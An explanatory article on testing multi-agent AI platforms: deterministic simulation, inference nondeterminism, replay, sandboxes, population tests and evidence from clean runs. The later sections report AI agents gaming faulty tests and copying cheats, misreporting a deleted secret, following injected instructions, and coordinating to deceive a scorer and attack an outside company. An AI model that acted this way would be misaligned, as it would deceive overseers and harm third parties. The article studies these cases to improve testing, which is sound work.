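A simulator can repeat a run only if nothing outside its control affects the run. As eatonphil explains, developers who build their own simulator must write the software to receive its clock and random seed from outside, run on one thread, and never block that thread while waiting for a disk or network. This is hard to add later. The company Polar Signals had to modify the part of Go that schedules concurrent tasks. A platform that depends on separate databases and message queues is even harder to fit into one process.

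Antithesis avoids most of this work by controlling the computer instead of the program. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* describes a virtual machine whose clock depends only on what the software inside it has already done. Each virtual machine uses a single processor core, because multiple cores could interleave their steps differently on each run.

Antithesis' *Prerequisites* requires Linux containers compiled for x86 processors and a program that generates work for the system. The test environment has no internet access, so customers must supply every outside service themselves, using either the real software or a mock.

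The same seed may also produce a different run after the code changes, so a developer who finds a bug should turn the failing sequence into a separate test. Wilson also warns that a simulator can appear to test a great deal while exploring very little. For example, if the simulated customers never request two refunds for the same order, most seeds will miss the double refund.

### Why hosted models don't repeat themselves

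An agent platform that calls a hosted model does not meet the main condition for deterministic simulation. Pshenichkin points out that connecting a deterministic system to a nondeterministic channel makes the whole system nondeterministic. Tests would also run more slowly, since a simulated clock can't speed up a live model call.

Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer.

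In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs a huge number of additions, and a tiny difference in the results can change which token scores highest.

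A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch changes how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers attributed the variation to GPU cores finishing at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause, because the same batch of requests gives the same results every time.

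In the lab's experiment, a Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With new GPU code that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this code and 26 seconds with the normal code.

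Differences in wording may be harmless, but answers can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Developers quickly built the fix into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported that the new mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average and recommended it mainly for debugging. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can repeat even above temperature zero. But it affects everyone on the server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which one request that needed exact repetition cut the output of a server handling 11 requests by 56%.

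These modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, the way the server split up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups gave identical results throughout. With Gemma 3 4B, all four gave mismatches in every type of test. They compared the raw scores behind each token, so a mismatch didn't necessarily change the text. They also built an engine with machine-checked proofs, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but was slower than the ordinary modes.

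Deterministic inference is getting faster. Xin and colleagues' system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the shape of the batch fixed, which lets them use mostly ordinary GPU code. These methods help people who run their own models, but customers of a hosted model usually can't control the batch, and some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

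### Three substitutes for the hosted model

A scripted stand-in can take the model's place, as in the partition and concurrency tests. After a timeout, it might use the simulator's random number generator to choose between retrying, checking the payment, asking a person and giving up. This keeps the run repeatable and fast, so a tester can search thousands of seeds. But the test contains no real model, and the stand-in does only what its programmer thought of. Donheiser (2026) objects in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* that such tests cover the scaffolding and not the agent. That is true, but many double refunds come from the scaffolding.

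Tests can reuse recorded responses from a real model. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that saves each exchange with a model in a file and later answers matching requests from that file. A replay takes milliseconds and needs no model calls. But it covers only the requests in the file, and gives only one of the many responses the model might have written to each.

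The remaining option is to run a deterministic local model. Unlike a recording, it can respond to new requests. However, the strongest hosted models can't be downloaded, so the test may use a different model from the one customers will use. A local model would also run slowly in a single-core virtual machine.

Exact repetition takes more than a fixed seed. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two local models ran every case eight times at temperature zero with the same seed. On a set of data problems, Qwen 2.5 7B reached the same decision all eight times in 94% of cases, and GPT-OSS 20B in 84%. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) achieved exact repetition by also switching off one optimisation and reloading the model between calls, but some numerical differences remained between types of hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in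 LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change the output. Testers therefore have to keep the same hardware and software for as long as a test needs to be repeatable.

### When a recording goes out of date

Suppose the refund shop recorded a run in which the provider paid but the confirmation got lost. Agent A's model received three requests:

| Request | New information for the model | Recorded response |
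|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 approved for order 1001, no refund yet | Call the refund tool |
| 2 | The call timed out | Call the refund tool |
| 3 | The tool has paid | Write "refunded" |

The customer received €80. A developer first tries to fix this by having the platform attach the key "refund-1001" to every call. To test the change, the developer replays the model's responses and runs the new platform code against a simulated provider. The provider now pays only once, but its replies don't change, so A's model would have received the same text and the recording is still valid.

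The developer then tries another repair, giving A a tool for checking payments and adding "Check the payment before trying again." to the end of the timeout message. This changes request 2, but the recorded response was generated for the old version. If the replay returns recorded responses in order, A calls the refund tool again and the repair seems to have failed. The live model might have checked the payment first, but the developer can only find out by making a new call to it.

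A careful replay tool detects the mismatch. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each response by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and the list of tools. Adding the payment-checking tool changes that list, so even request 1 no longer matches. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a replay that stops by default if a call has no recorded response or a recorded response is left unused. With checks this strict, correcting a typo in A's instructions can invalidate every recording. It helps to ignore differences that don't matter, as Docker's tool does with the random labels that some providers attach to tool calls.

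Docker advises developers to record again when an agent's instructions change significantly. On the same page, it suggests recording an expensive model once and testing a hundred versions of the agent against that recording. Reusing the recording makes sense when only the surrounding code changes, but not when the instructions change, because the recorded responses were generated under the old instructions.

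Recordings also limit which orderings a simulator can explore. In the 18 orderings that lead to a double refund, agents A and B both find no refund in the record, so one recording from each agent covers all 18, provided the prompts contain no timestamps. Neither recording covers the two harmless orderings, in which the second agent reads "refunded". With more agents and longer tasks, a new ordering will usually change what some agent reads. For faithful replay, *Repair or Resample?* requires that the recording also capture the scheduling decisions.

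### Chronicle: replaying some parts and running others

The test of the idempotency key replayed the model's recorded responses and ran the other parts live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls this cut-point replay. Developers mark the places where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. For each test, they decide which of these run live with new code and which return their recorded results.

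Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a trade of the wrong size, the deletion of a production file and a refund in which the agent used the order number as the amount. In the refund test, the model's first response came from the recording, and the repaired tool, which refuses refunds above a fixed limit, ran live. For all six incidents, the original code failed the test, while the repair and a harmless edit both passed. All three versions failed under a comparison method that replayed every call, because the tool's new code never ran.

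They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the rest, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the action. But each recording covers only one input. For example, a €500 limit would block a €1,001 refund for order 1001 but still allow an €87 refund for order 87.

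The experiment provides little evidence about real agents. Simple programs imitated the models in all six incidents, so 20 repetitions predictably gave identical results. Each incident had one agent and three steps, with no retries. With a real model, the output of any call that runs live would vary again.

Chronicle also returns responses in order and checks only the number of calls of each type. If the shop changed the timeout message but A still made three model calls, Chronicle would return the outdated response without warning. It doesn't record parallel tool calls, so it isn't yet suited to testing races between agents.

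### Causal Agent Replay: measuring how often a run repeats

Another approach is to let the model vary between replays and measure how often it chooses the recorded action again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) reports this as an action-match rate and doesn't promise exact repetition. Shah found that a local model did replay exactly when it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time, but the paper gives no match rates for hosted models.

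The tool uses the variation to find out which step caused a failure. It keeps the run as recorded up to a chosen step, has the model redo the decision at that step, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the failure occurs. In the lost-confirmation run, a new decision after the timeout might lead A to check the payment and prevent the double refund, but a new decision after the second payment is too late to prevent it. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step where a new decision makes a clear difference.

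When a failure requires two wrong steps, the tool can divide responsibility between them. In an artificial test that failed only if both steps went wrong, it assigned 0.44 to one and 0.45 to the other, close to an equal split of the correct total of 0.91. This could suit a double refund by A and B better than a method that must blame a single agent. But Shah checked the results only against artificial examples with known causes, and used mock tools throughout.

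A match rate also depends on what the tester compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. On the data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. The 84% may be too high, because the software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer. Refunds of €40 and €400 go through the same tool, so the shop should compare amounts and order numbers as well as the tool sequence.

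### Which bugs a simulator can reach

A simulator with scripted stand-ins for the agents is well suited to finding bugs in the platform's own code. It could reveal that the simple fencing rule accepts A's late payment if B's token hasn't arrived. It could crash the platform at every point between the ledger entry and the order update, or combine a crash with a partition and a duplicate delivery. These failures depend on which actions the agents can take, not on how often they take them.

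A simulator can't show what a live model would have chosen, such as whether A asks a person after a timeout, whether a checker trusts a wrong amount because two other agents used it, or whether agents start copying another agent's cheating. A tester can script a stand-in to do any of these, but only if the tester has already thought of them.

A failing simulation can still be used to test the live model. It produces the text that A would have received just before the second payment, and the tester can send this text to the live model many times and count how often it pays again. Some of the earlier messages will come from stand-ins, so the tester should rewrite them to resemble real ones. The shop should repair the platform even if the live model never pays twice, because the next version of the model may do so.

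## Sandboxes and simulated populations of agents

A deterministic simulator usually has to replace the live model, whereas a sandbox keeps the model and imitates some of its surroundings.

| What the sandbox imitates | What is real | What is faked | What the tester usually scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and files | The model and the agent's software | Outside services and the data in them | The final state of the records |
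| Users | The model, and often some tools | The customer's side of the conversation | Whether the conversation ended in the right action |
| A population | The models and the messages between them | The people, companies or town that the agents act for | Totals for the group, such as money gained or rules broken |

### Imitation tools and files

The simplest sandbox for the refund shop is a copy of the order record and a refund tool that writes to a ledger instead of paying. Li's six simulated services worked this way.

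*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing sandboxes whose tools differ greatly in realism. In the LM-Emulated Sandbox, a language model invents each tool's response. Testers can add new tools quickly, but the responses may differ from those of the real tools, and there may be no real database to check at the end. OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real shell, file system, browser and messaging service inside an isolated container, and has more than 350 tasks. Fixed rules check the final state, and a language model reads the run for unsafe actions that the agent attempted without success, though the model is less reliable in subtle cases.

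The shop could use its real order database and lock service, since it controls both, and simulate only the payment provider. The simulation should include the provider's slow responses and failures, because otherwise the sandbox only repeats the clean demonstration for longer.

### Users played by a model

Many sandboxes also use a second language model to play the customer, following a short brief such as "Your order arrived broken, you want €40 back, and you have lost the order number". The two models exchange messages until the matter is settled, and a program then checks the order record.

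Testing long conversations matters because some failures take several steps to occur. Shapira and colleagues cite HAICosystem, which simulates both users and tools, for the finding that single-message tests can substantially underestimate risk.

A simulated customer can make the test too easy by describing the problem more clearly than most people would. It can also make the test unfair by giving the wrong order number, so that the agent gets the blame for the customer's mistake.

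Shapira and colleagues' own experiment, in which people tried to break live agents, includes behaviour that a short brief might never produce. One agent, Ash, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed the researcher the edits, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people. It stayed on the server only because its owner stepped in. In another case, several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by changing a display name and opening a new private chat.

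The shop can measure how much its simulated customers distort the results. It could take 200 old complaints, have employees act out each one with the agents, and then have a model do the same. If the agents handled 90% of one set correctly and 80% of the other, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running more simulated conversations wouldn't reveal the distortion, because they would all share it.

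### A market of 400 agents

In population tests, many agents act for different people or companies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes an artificial market for restaurant meals and building work. The larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The agents can search, send messages, propose an order, pay and receive replies. The models and their conversations are real, but the customers, menus and money are invented.

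Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The score for a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is what the customer's wishes are worth, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every wish and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs €11 on average, with outdoor seating, so V is €22. Paying €10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 12, while paying €10 at one without it scores −10. The total over all customers is the market's consumer welfare.

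This is a reliable oracle because the testers invented the customers' wishes and can calculate the best possible result. They can also compare the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest business that sells the right items. Most of the commercial models beat that rule even when they had to do the searching themselves. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

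When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned.

Every model also accepted the first proposal it received in 60–100% of cases, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly. In their mildest example, however, agents accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of only 4.5. It is also unclear whether this bias harmed customers. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of the order of search results, and if they were identical here too, a customer lost nothing by taking the first offer.

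A tester could find this bias by sending three proposals to one customer agent, so it isn't an emergent failure by the definition used earlier. The emergent failure would come later, if businesses stopped improving their offers and competed only on speed. The experiment couldn't show that, because neither the agents nor the market changed in response to earlier sales.

Bansal and colleagues also planted dishonest businesses. Some advertised fake awards, and others hid instructions to the customer agents in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but the same test design would work with them.

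### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Simulated markets usually run briefly, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran agents together for 15 days. The researchers work at Emergence AI, which built the platform, so their claims need more scrutiny than an outsider's.

Each world is a town with more than 40 places, over 120 tools and ten agents with roles such as engineer or mediator. The town's weather and news come from live sources. Agents lose energy over time and can die if they don't replenish it. They can propose rules at the town hall, and a proposal passes with 70% of the votes. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, although the agents have tools for all three.

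Five worlds started under the same conditions with different models:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all within four days | Extreme | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Medium | More activity than in any other world |

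Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its companions, because models acted differently in the mixed world. This conclusion is plausible and supports testing the whole platform. But the team ran each world several times and published results from only one run of each, which it chose as representative. It reports that the overall pattern stayed the same across runs, but does not give the spread. Ten agents in one town influence one another, so each run is closer to one observation than to ten. Emergence AI's web page about the platform, *Emergence World*, describes the field as moving "from entertainment to rigorous science", which would require publishing results for every run.

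Some of the interpretations are also doubtful. The team calls the Claude world deliberative, but on its own scale, approval above 85% is a sign of rubber-stamping. In the mixed world, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which the team suggests may reflect restraint among the agents. It may also have levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since seven of the ten had died by the end.

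Agents in the mixed world voted to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival and published a welcome letter. If the shop's record reads "refunded" when no money has moved, its agents could build on the error in the same way, and a test that runs for days gives such an error time to spread.

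The crime figures are harder to apply because a refund agent has no tool for physical assault. The shop should instead test its agents with temptations they will face in use, such as a way to approve their own refunds. It may also want to turn off the live news and weather, which the platform allows, because they make the town more realistic but make it harder to trace behaviour to a cause.

### Agents with real accounts

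Shapira and colleagues ran a more realistic test, giving six agents real email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used them or tried to break them. Some of the private data was fake, including the bank details of an invented owner.

The team reports no overall score, only 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which its attempts mostly failed. These cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

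Many of the failures needed only one agent. An agent named Ash promised to keep a researcher's secret, then reset its owner's local email setup to get rid of the message. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's website. Another agent refused to give out a social security number, then forwarded the whole email containing it. A tester could find both problems with one agent, a mailbox, and a program that checks what stays in the mailbox and what is sent from it.

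Other failures depended on how the agents communicated:

- A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They were still exchanging messages nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a job that would check for new messages indefinitely.
- In a shared channel, Flux read its own earlier messages as the work of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare. It took about six minutes to clear up the confusion.
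- An outsider persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" in a document that the outsider could edit, and later added harmful instructions. Ash followed them and sent the link to another agent without being asked.
- Two agents rejected an email that claimed someone had stolen their owner's chat account. They then confirmed the owner's identity by asking that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

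The last case would pass a test that scored only the final decision, because the email was a trick and the agents were right to reject it. But if a thief had taken over the account, the same check would have confirmed the thief as the owner. To catch this flaw, a tester needs a second version of the scenario in which the warning is true.

Interaction between agents also helped. One agent moved a file for a researcher, and another warned it that she had asked both of them to do this. The two then agreed on a stricter policy without a person telling them to.

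Observers can also misread a live test. The experiment with endless replies began after an owner saw two agents writing to each other and shut one down in a panic, although a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even in the main experiment, people started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of how they act alone.

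### Moltbook and the ordinary security review

Ash also posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, far more than any of these sandboxes could hold. Several of the failures they documented involved posts or attempted posts there. The cases concern agents that used the site, not the security of its software.

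| What happened | What could have found it before launch |
|---|---|
| Ash published the names of six researchers | A sandbox with one agent and an imitation social network |
| Ash posted about deleting the secret, and another agent listed it for "arrest" as a credential thief | A population test in which agents read and react to each other's posts |
| An impostor posing as Ash's owner had it email a false accusation to all its contacts and try to post it on Moltbook | An ordinary security review |

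An ordinary security review examines who can log in, who can change each record and what each account may do. It would have shown that Ash recognised its owner in a new chat by display name, which anyone can change. The chat service also gives every user a permanent number, and Ash did check that number when someone tried the same impersonation in a channel it already knew. The review would also have found that an outsider could edit the constitution.

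Neither discovery needed a large simulation. If the refund shop's agents accept orders from anyone called "Manager", the shop should fix that before paying for thousands of test conversations. It can add code that requires a verified account for every large refund. A sandbox can then show whether agents still try to help an impostor in ways the check doesn't cover, such as revealing a customer's address.

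The false accusation against Ash is harder to predict from a review, since each agent was using its account as intended: one described its actions and another judged them. A population test could plant a post like Ash's among 50 agents and count how many repeat the accusation or act on it, though the result would still be a guess about what happens among millions.

The agents also resisted some attacks. A researcher asked one of them to post a fake system update on Moltbook. The update contained hidden instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. This is encouraging, but one refusal isn't enough to rely on, because the impostor succeeded after several failed attempts.

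### One planted cheater

Planting a post is a kind of fault injection into behaviour, and Vaid used the same idea to study cheating. The tester adds an agent that breaks a rule, or a record of such an agent's work, instead of damaging a message, and observes whether other agents also break it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

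A typical run works like this:

1. An agent receives a programming problem with a set of tests. One test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it.
2. The instructions forbid writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent that can't complete the task should write "ABORT" and explain why.
3. The agent can open a shared record of its teammates' code. In some runs, the record contains a cheat labelled "accepted". In the control runs, it is empty or contains only honest work.
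4. A program flags suspected cheats, and language models that don't know which version the agent saw check them.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. In teams running on that model, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

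Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been caught. When the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. One explanation is that the record also shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

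When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each order might therefore limit the spread of cheating on a refund platform.

### How far the cheating travelled

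Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and the record didn't label any of it as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11% is about 21 of them. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these early cheats must have had another cause. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record, which suggests that seeing such failures led to some of the early cheating.

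All 12 networks contained a planted cheater, so the results don't show how much cheating would have developed without one. The gap between 44% and 2% may also be partly due to differences between tasks, because no agent cheated on a second problem that Vaid used. The smaller experiments, where Vaid changed only the record, provide stronger evidence of copying.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

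The refund shop could run a similar test by planting an order in which payment agent A exceeded its limit and the auditor approved the refund. It would then give agent B a comparable request and count how often B exceeds its own limit. The control would be the same order with a refund within the limit. Other versions could mark the excessive refund as rejected, or remove it. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates for refunds could be very different.

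### A sandbox that harmed an outsider

In July 2026, another set of impossible tasks led to a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many were not, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

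The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. It describes these events:

- On 8 July, agents began to exchange messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.
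- Within hours, they had a general way to produce the answers. They assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they started looking for ways to deceive it.
- Over the next days, they divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.
- On 11 July, most of the agents then using the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.
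- The attack declined on 12 July, when many of the runs ended, and its last significant activity was on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an early article based on OpenAI's statement, The Decoder reported that the agents attacked to steal solutions. METR found that many agents already considered their own task impossible, so they had little use for a solution.

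METR believes the agents did not need the attack even to cheat, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade and their first answers would have passed.

### What the group added

A test of one agent could have revealed part of the problem, because a lone agent given an impossible task might also have looked for a way to cheat. But together the agents did things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have done alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

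Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they continued because it would help their "peers". This resembles the copied group behaviour in Vaid's experiments, except that these agents also gave each other orders. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, which could partly explain their readiness to help.

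Unlike Vaid's study, this was an accident with no control group, so nobody can tell how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board, or whether a smaller group would have stopped earlier.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, although METR states that the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the logs because they were so long. These agents sometimes made mistakes, and Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. In about 7% of the logs, agents had replaced some tool results with false ones. The cases METR found were small trials, but they show that a log isn't a safe test oracle if the agents under test can change it.

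### Keeping the test from doing damage

The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar sandbox failures, and METR has recorded dozens more across the major AI companies. Testers therefore need a fault model for the sandbox itself.

Some precautions follow from what went wrong in July. Before the agents start, the tester can run a known solution to each task and drop any task that lacks one. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into as intended. Letting agents report that a task is impossible also helps, but Vaid's agents had that option and many still cheated.

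People who didn't build the sandbox should test its isolation separately, with harmless programs that try to contact each other and the outside world. During the run, an alarm should monitor the whole group, because hundreds of agents working on the same unexpected project are easier to notice than one agent behaving slightly oddly. Like a chaos experiment, the test needs a stop rule, and a person or program outside the agents' reach must be able to apply it.

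The most useful precaution for the refund shop is to keep real payment credentials, real customer addresses and any working connection to the provider out of the sandbox. If agent A then finds a way around the imitation refund tool, it still can't pay anyone.

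## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose the refund platform has passed every test, from fault injection to the sandbox. To conclude that it is fit to launch, the shop has to accept five premises:

1. The tests included enough runs.
2. They caused the right faults.
3. The oracle would have caught any failure.
4. The agents behave the same way in use as in the tests.
5. Nothing important changes after launch.

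All five are open to doubt, but some are much easier to defend than others.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If the platform fails in a fraction p of its sessions, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 runs, it is roughly

3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of queries. If the shop handles 100,000 sessions a day, a 1% rate means 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the shop would need about 300,000 clean runs.

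The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of ten clean runs, where the upper bound is about 26%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure in the next run at only 1 in 12, or about 8%. Even at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure.

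*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that clean results are good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. If a system fails once in 100 runs, a test with 299 runs will show at least one failure 95% of the time. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, even a test with 520 runs will show no failures 59% of the time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the shop's 300 runs consist of 12 customer requests, each repeated 25 times. A model usually responds to the same text in much the same way, so the 25th run of a request adds little information to the first few. If the model has a weakness that none of the 12 requests tests, none of the 300 runs will reveal it.

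Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same request. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 runs then count as about 88, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. This is only an approximation, and the shop would have to estimate ρ from its own results. Using a fresh customer request for every run avoids the problem, but even then the result applies only to the model that the shop tested.

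Published results often omit information readers need for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task can't simply substitute for independent trials, and that a reported failure rate of 0% without the number of trials doesn't establish that there were no failures, because the rate may have been rounded.

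Fault injection is the best remedy for a shortage of runs because it makes rare failures common. Suppose the provider's confirmation gets lost in one session in 1,000, and a flawed platform then issues a second refund half the time. Double refunds would occur in 0.05% of ordinary sessions, and the shop would need about 6,000 clean sessions to rule out that rate. If the tester drops the confirmation on purpose, the flawed platform fails in half of the runs. Five clean runs are then enough, because the flawed platform would pass all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

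Kaur makes the same point more generally, arguing that the value of a test depends on how differently good and bad systems perform in it. A fault so severe that every platform fails would not help distinguish good platforms from bad ones. To measure this difference, the shop could run each test on an old version of its platform without idempotency keys and count how often the test catches the double refund.

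With fault injection, 300 clean runs can also support a much stronger claim. If the confirmation was lost in all of them, double refunds occur in at most about 1% of sessions with that fault. Since only one session in 1,000 has it, the shop can expect at most about one double refund a day from this cause, rather than 1,000. But the shop has to know how often the fault occurs in real use, and the claim applies only to this fault.

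### Choosing among 44,850 pairs of faults

MAS-FIRE has 15 types of fault. If each could occur at 20 points in the refund platform, a tester can work through all 15 × 20 = 300 single faults one by one. But the platform's safeguards may handle each fault when it occurs alone and still fail when two occur together. The 300 faults form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million combinations of three.

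Running every pair 300 times would take about 13.5 million runs and cost about $2.6 million, based on the average of $0.19 per monitored run in the TraceFix experiments.

Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced in 2015, reduces the number of combinations by starting from a successful run and asking what made it succeed. Suppose the shop wants to be sure that the auditor learns of every refund:

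1. The tester takes the trace of a successful run and works backwards from the outcome. The auditor can learn of the refund from the order record, provided the provider's confirmation reaches payment agent A and A's update reaches the record. The auditor can also learn of it from the provider's daily statement.
2. A program looks for the smallest sets of faults that would block both routes. The statement has to go missing, along with either the confirmation or the update, so there are two pairs to test.
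3. The tester injects each pair. If the auditor never learns of the refund, the tester has found a weakness.
4. If the auditor still learns of it, perhaps because reconciliation found the payment, the tester adds that route to the list and looks for sets of faults that block all three.

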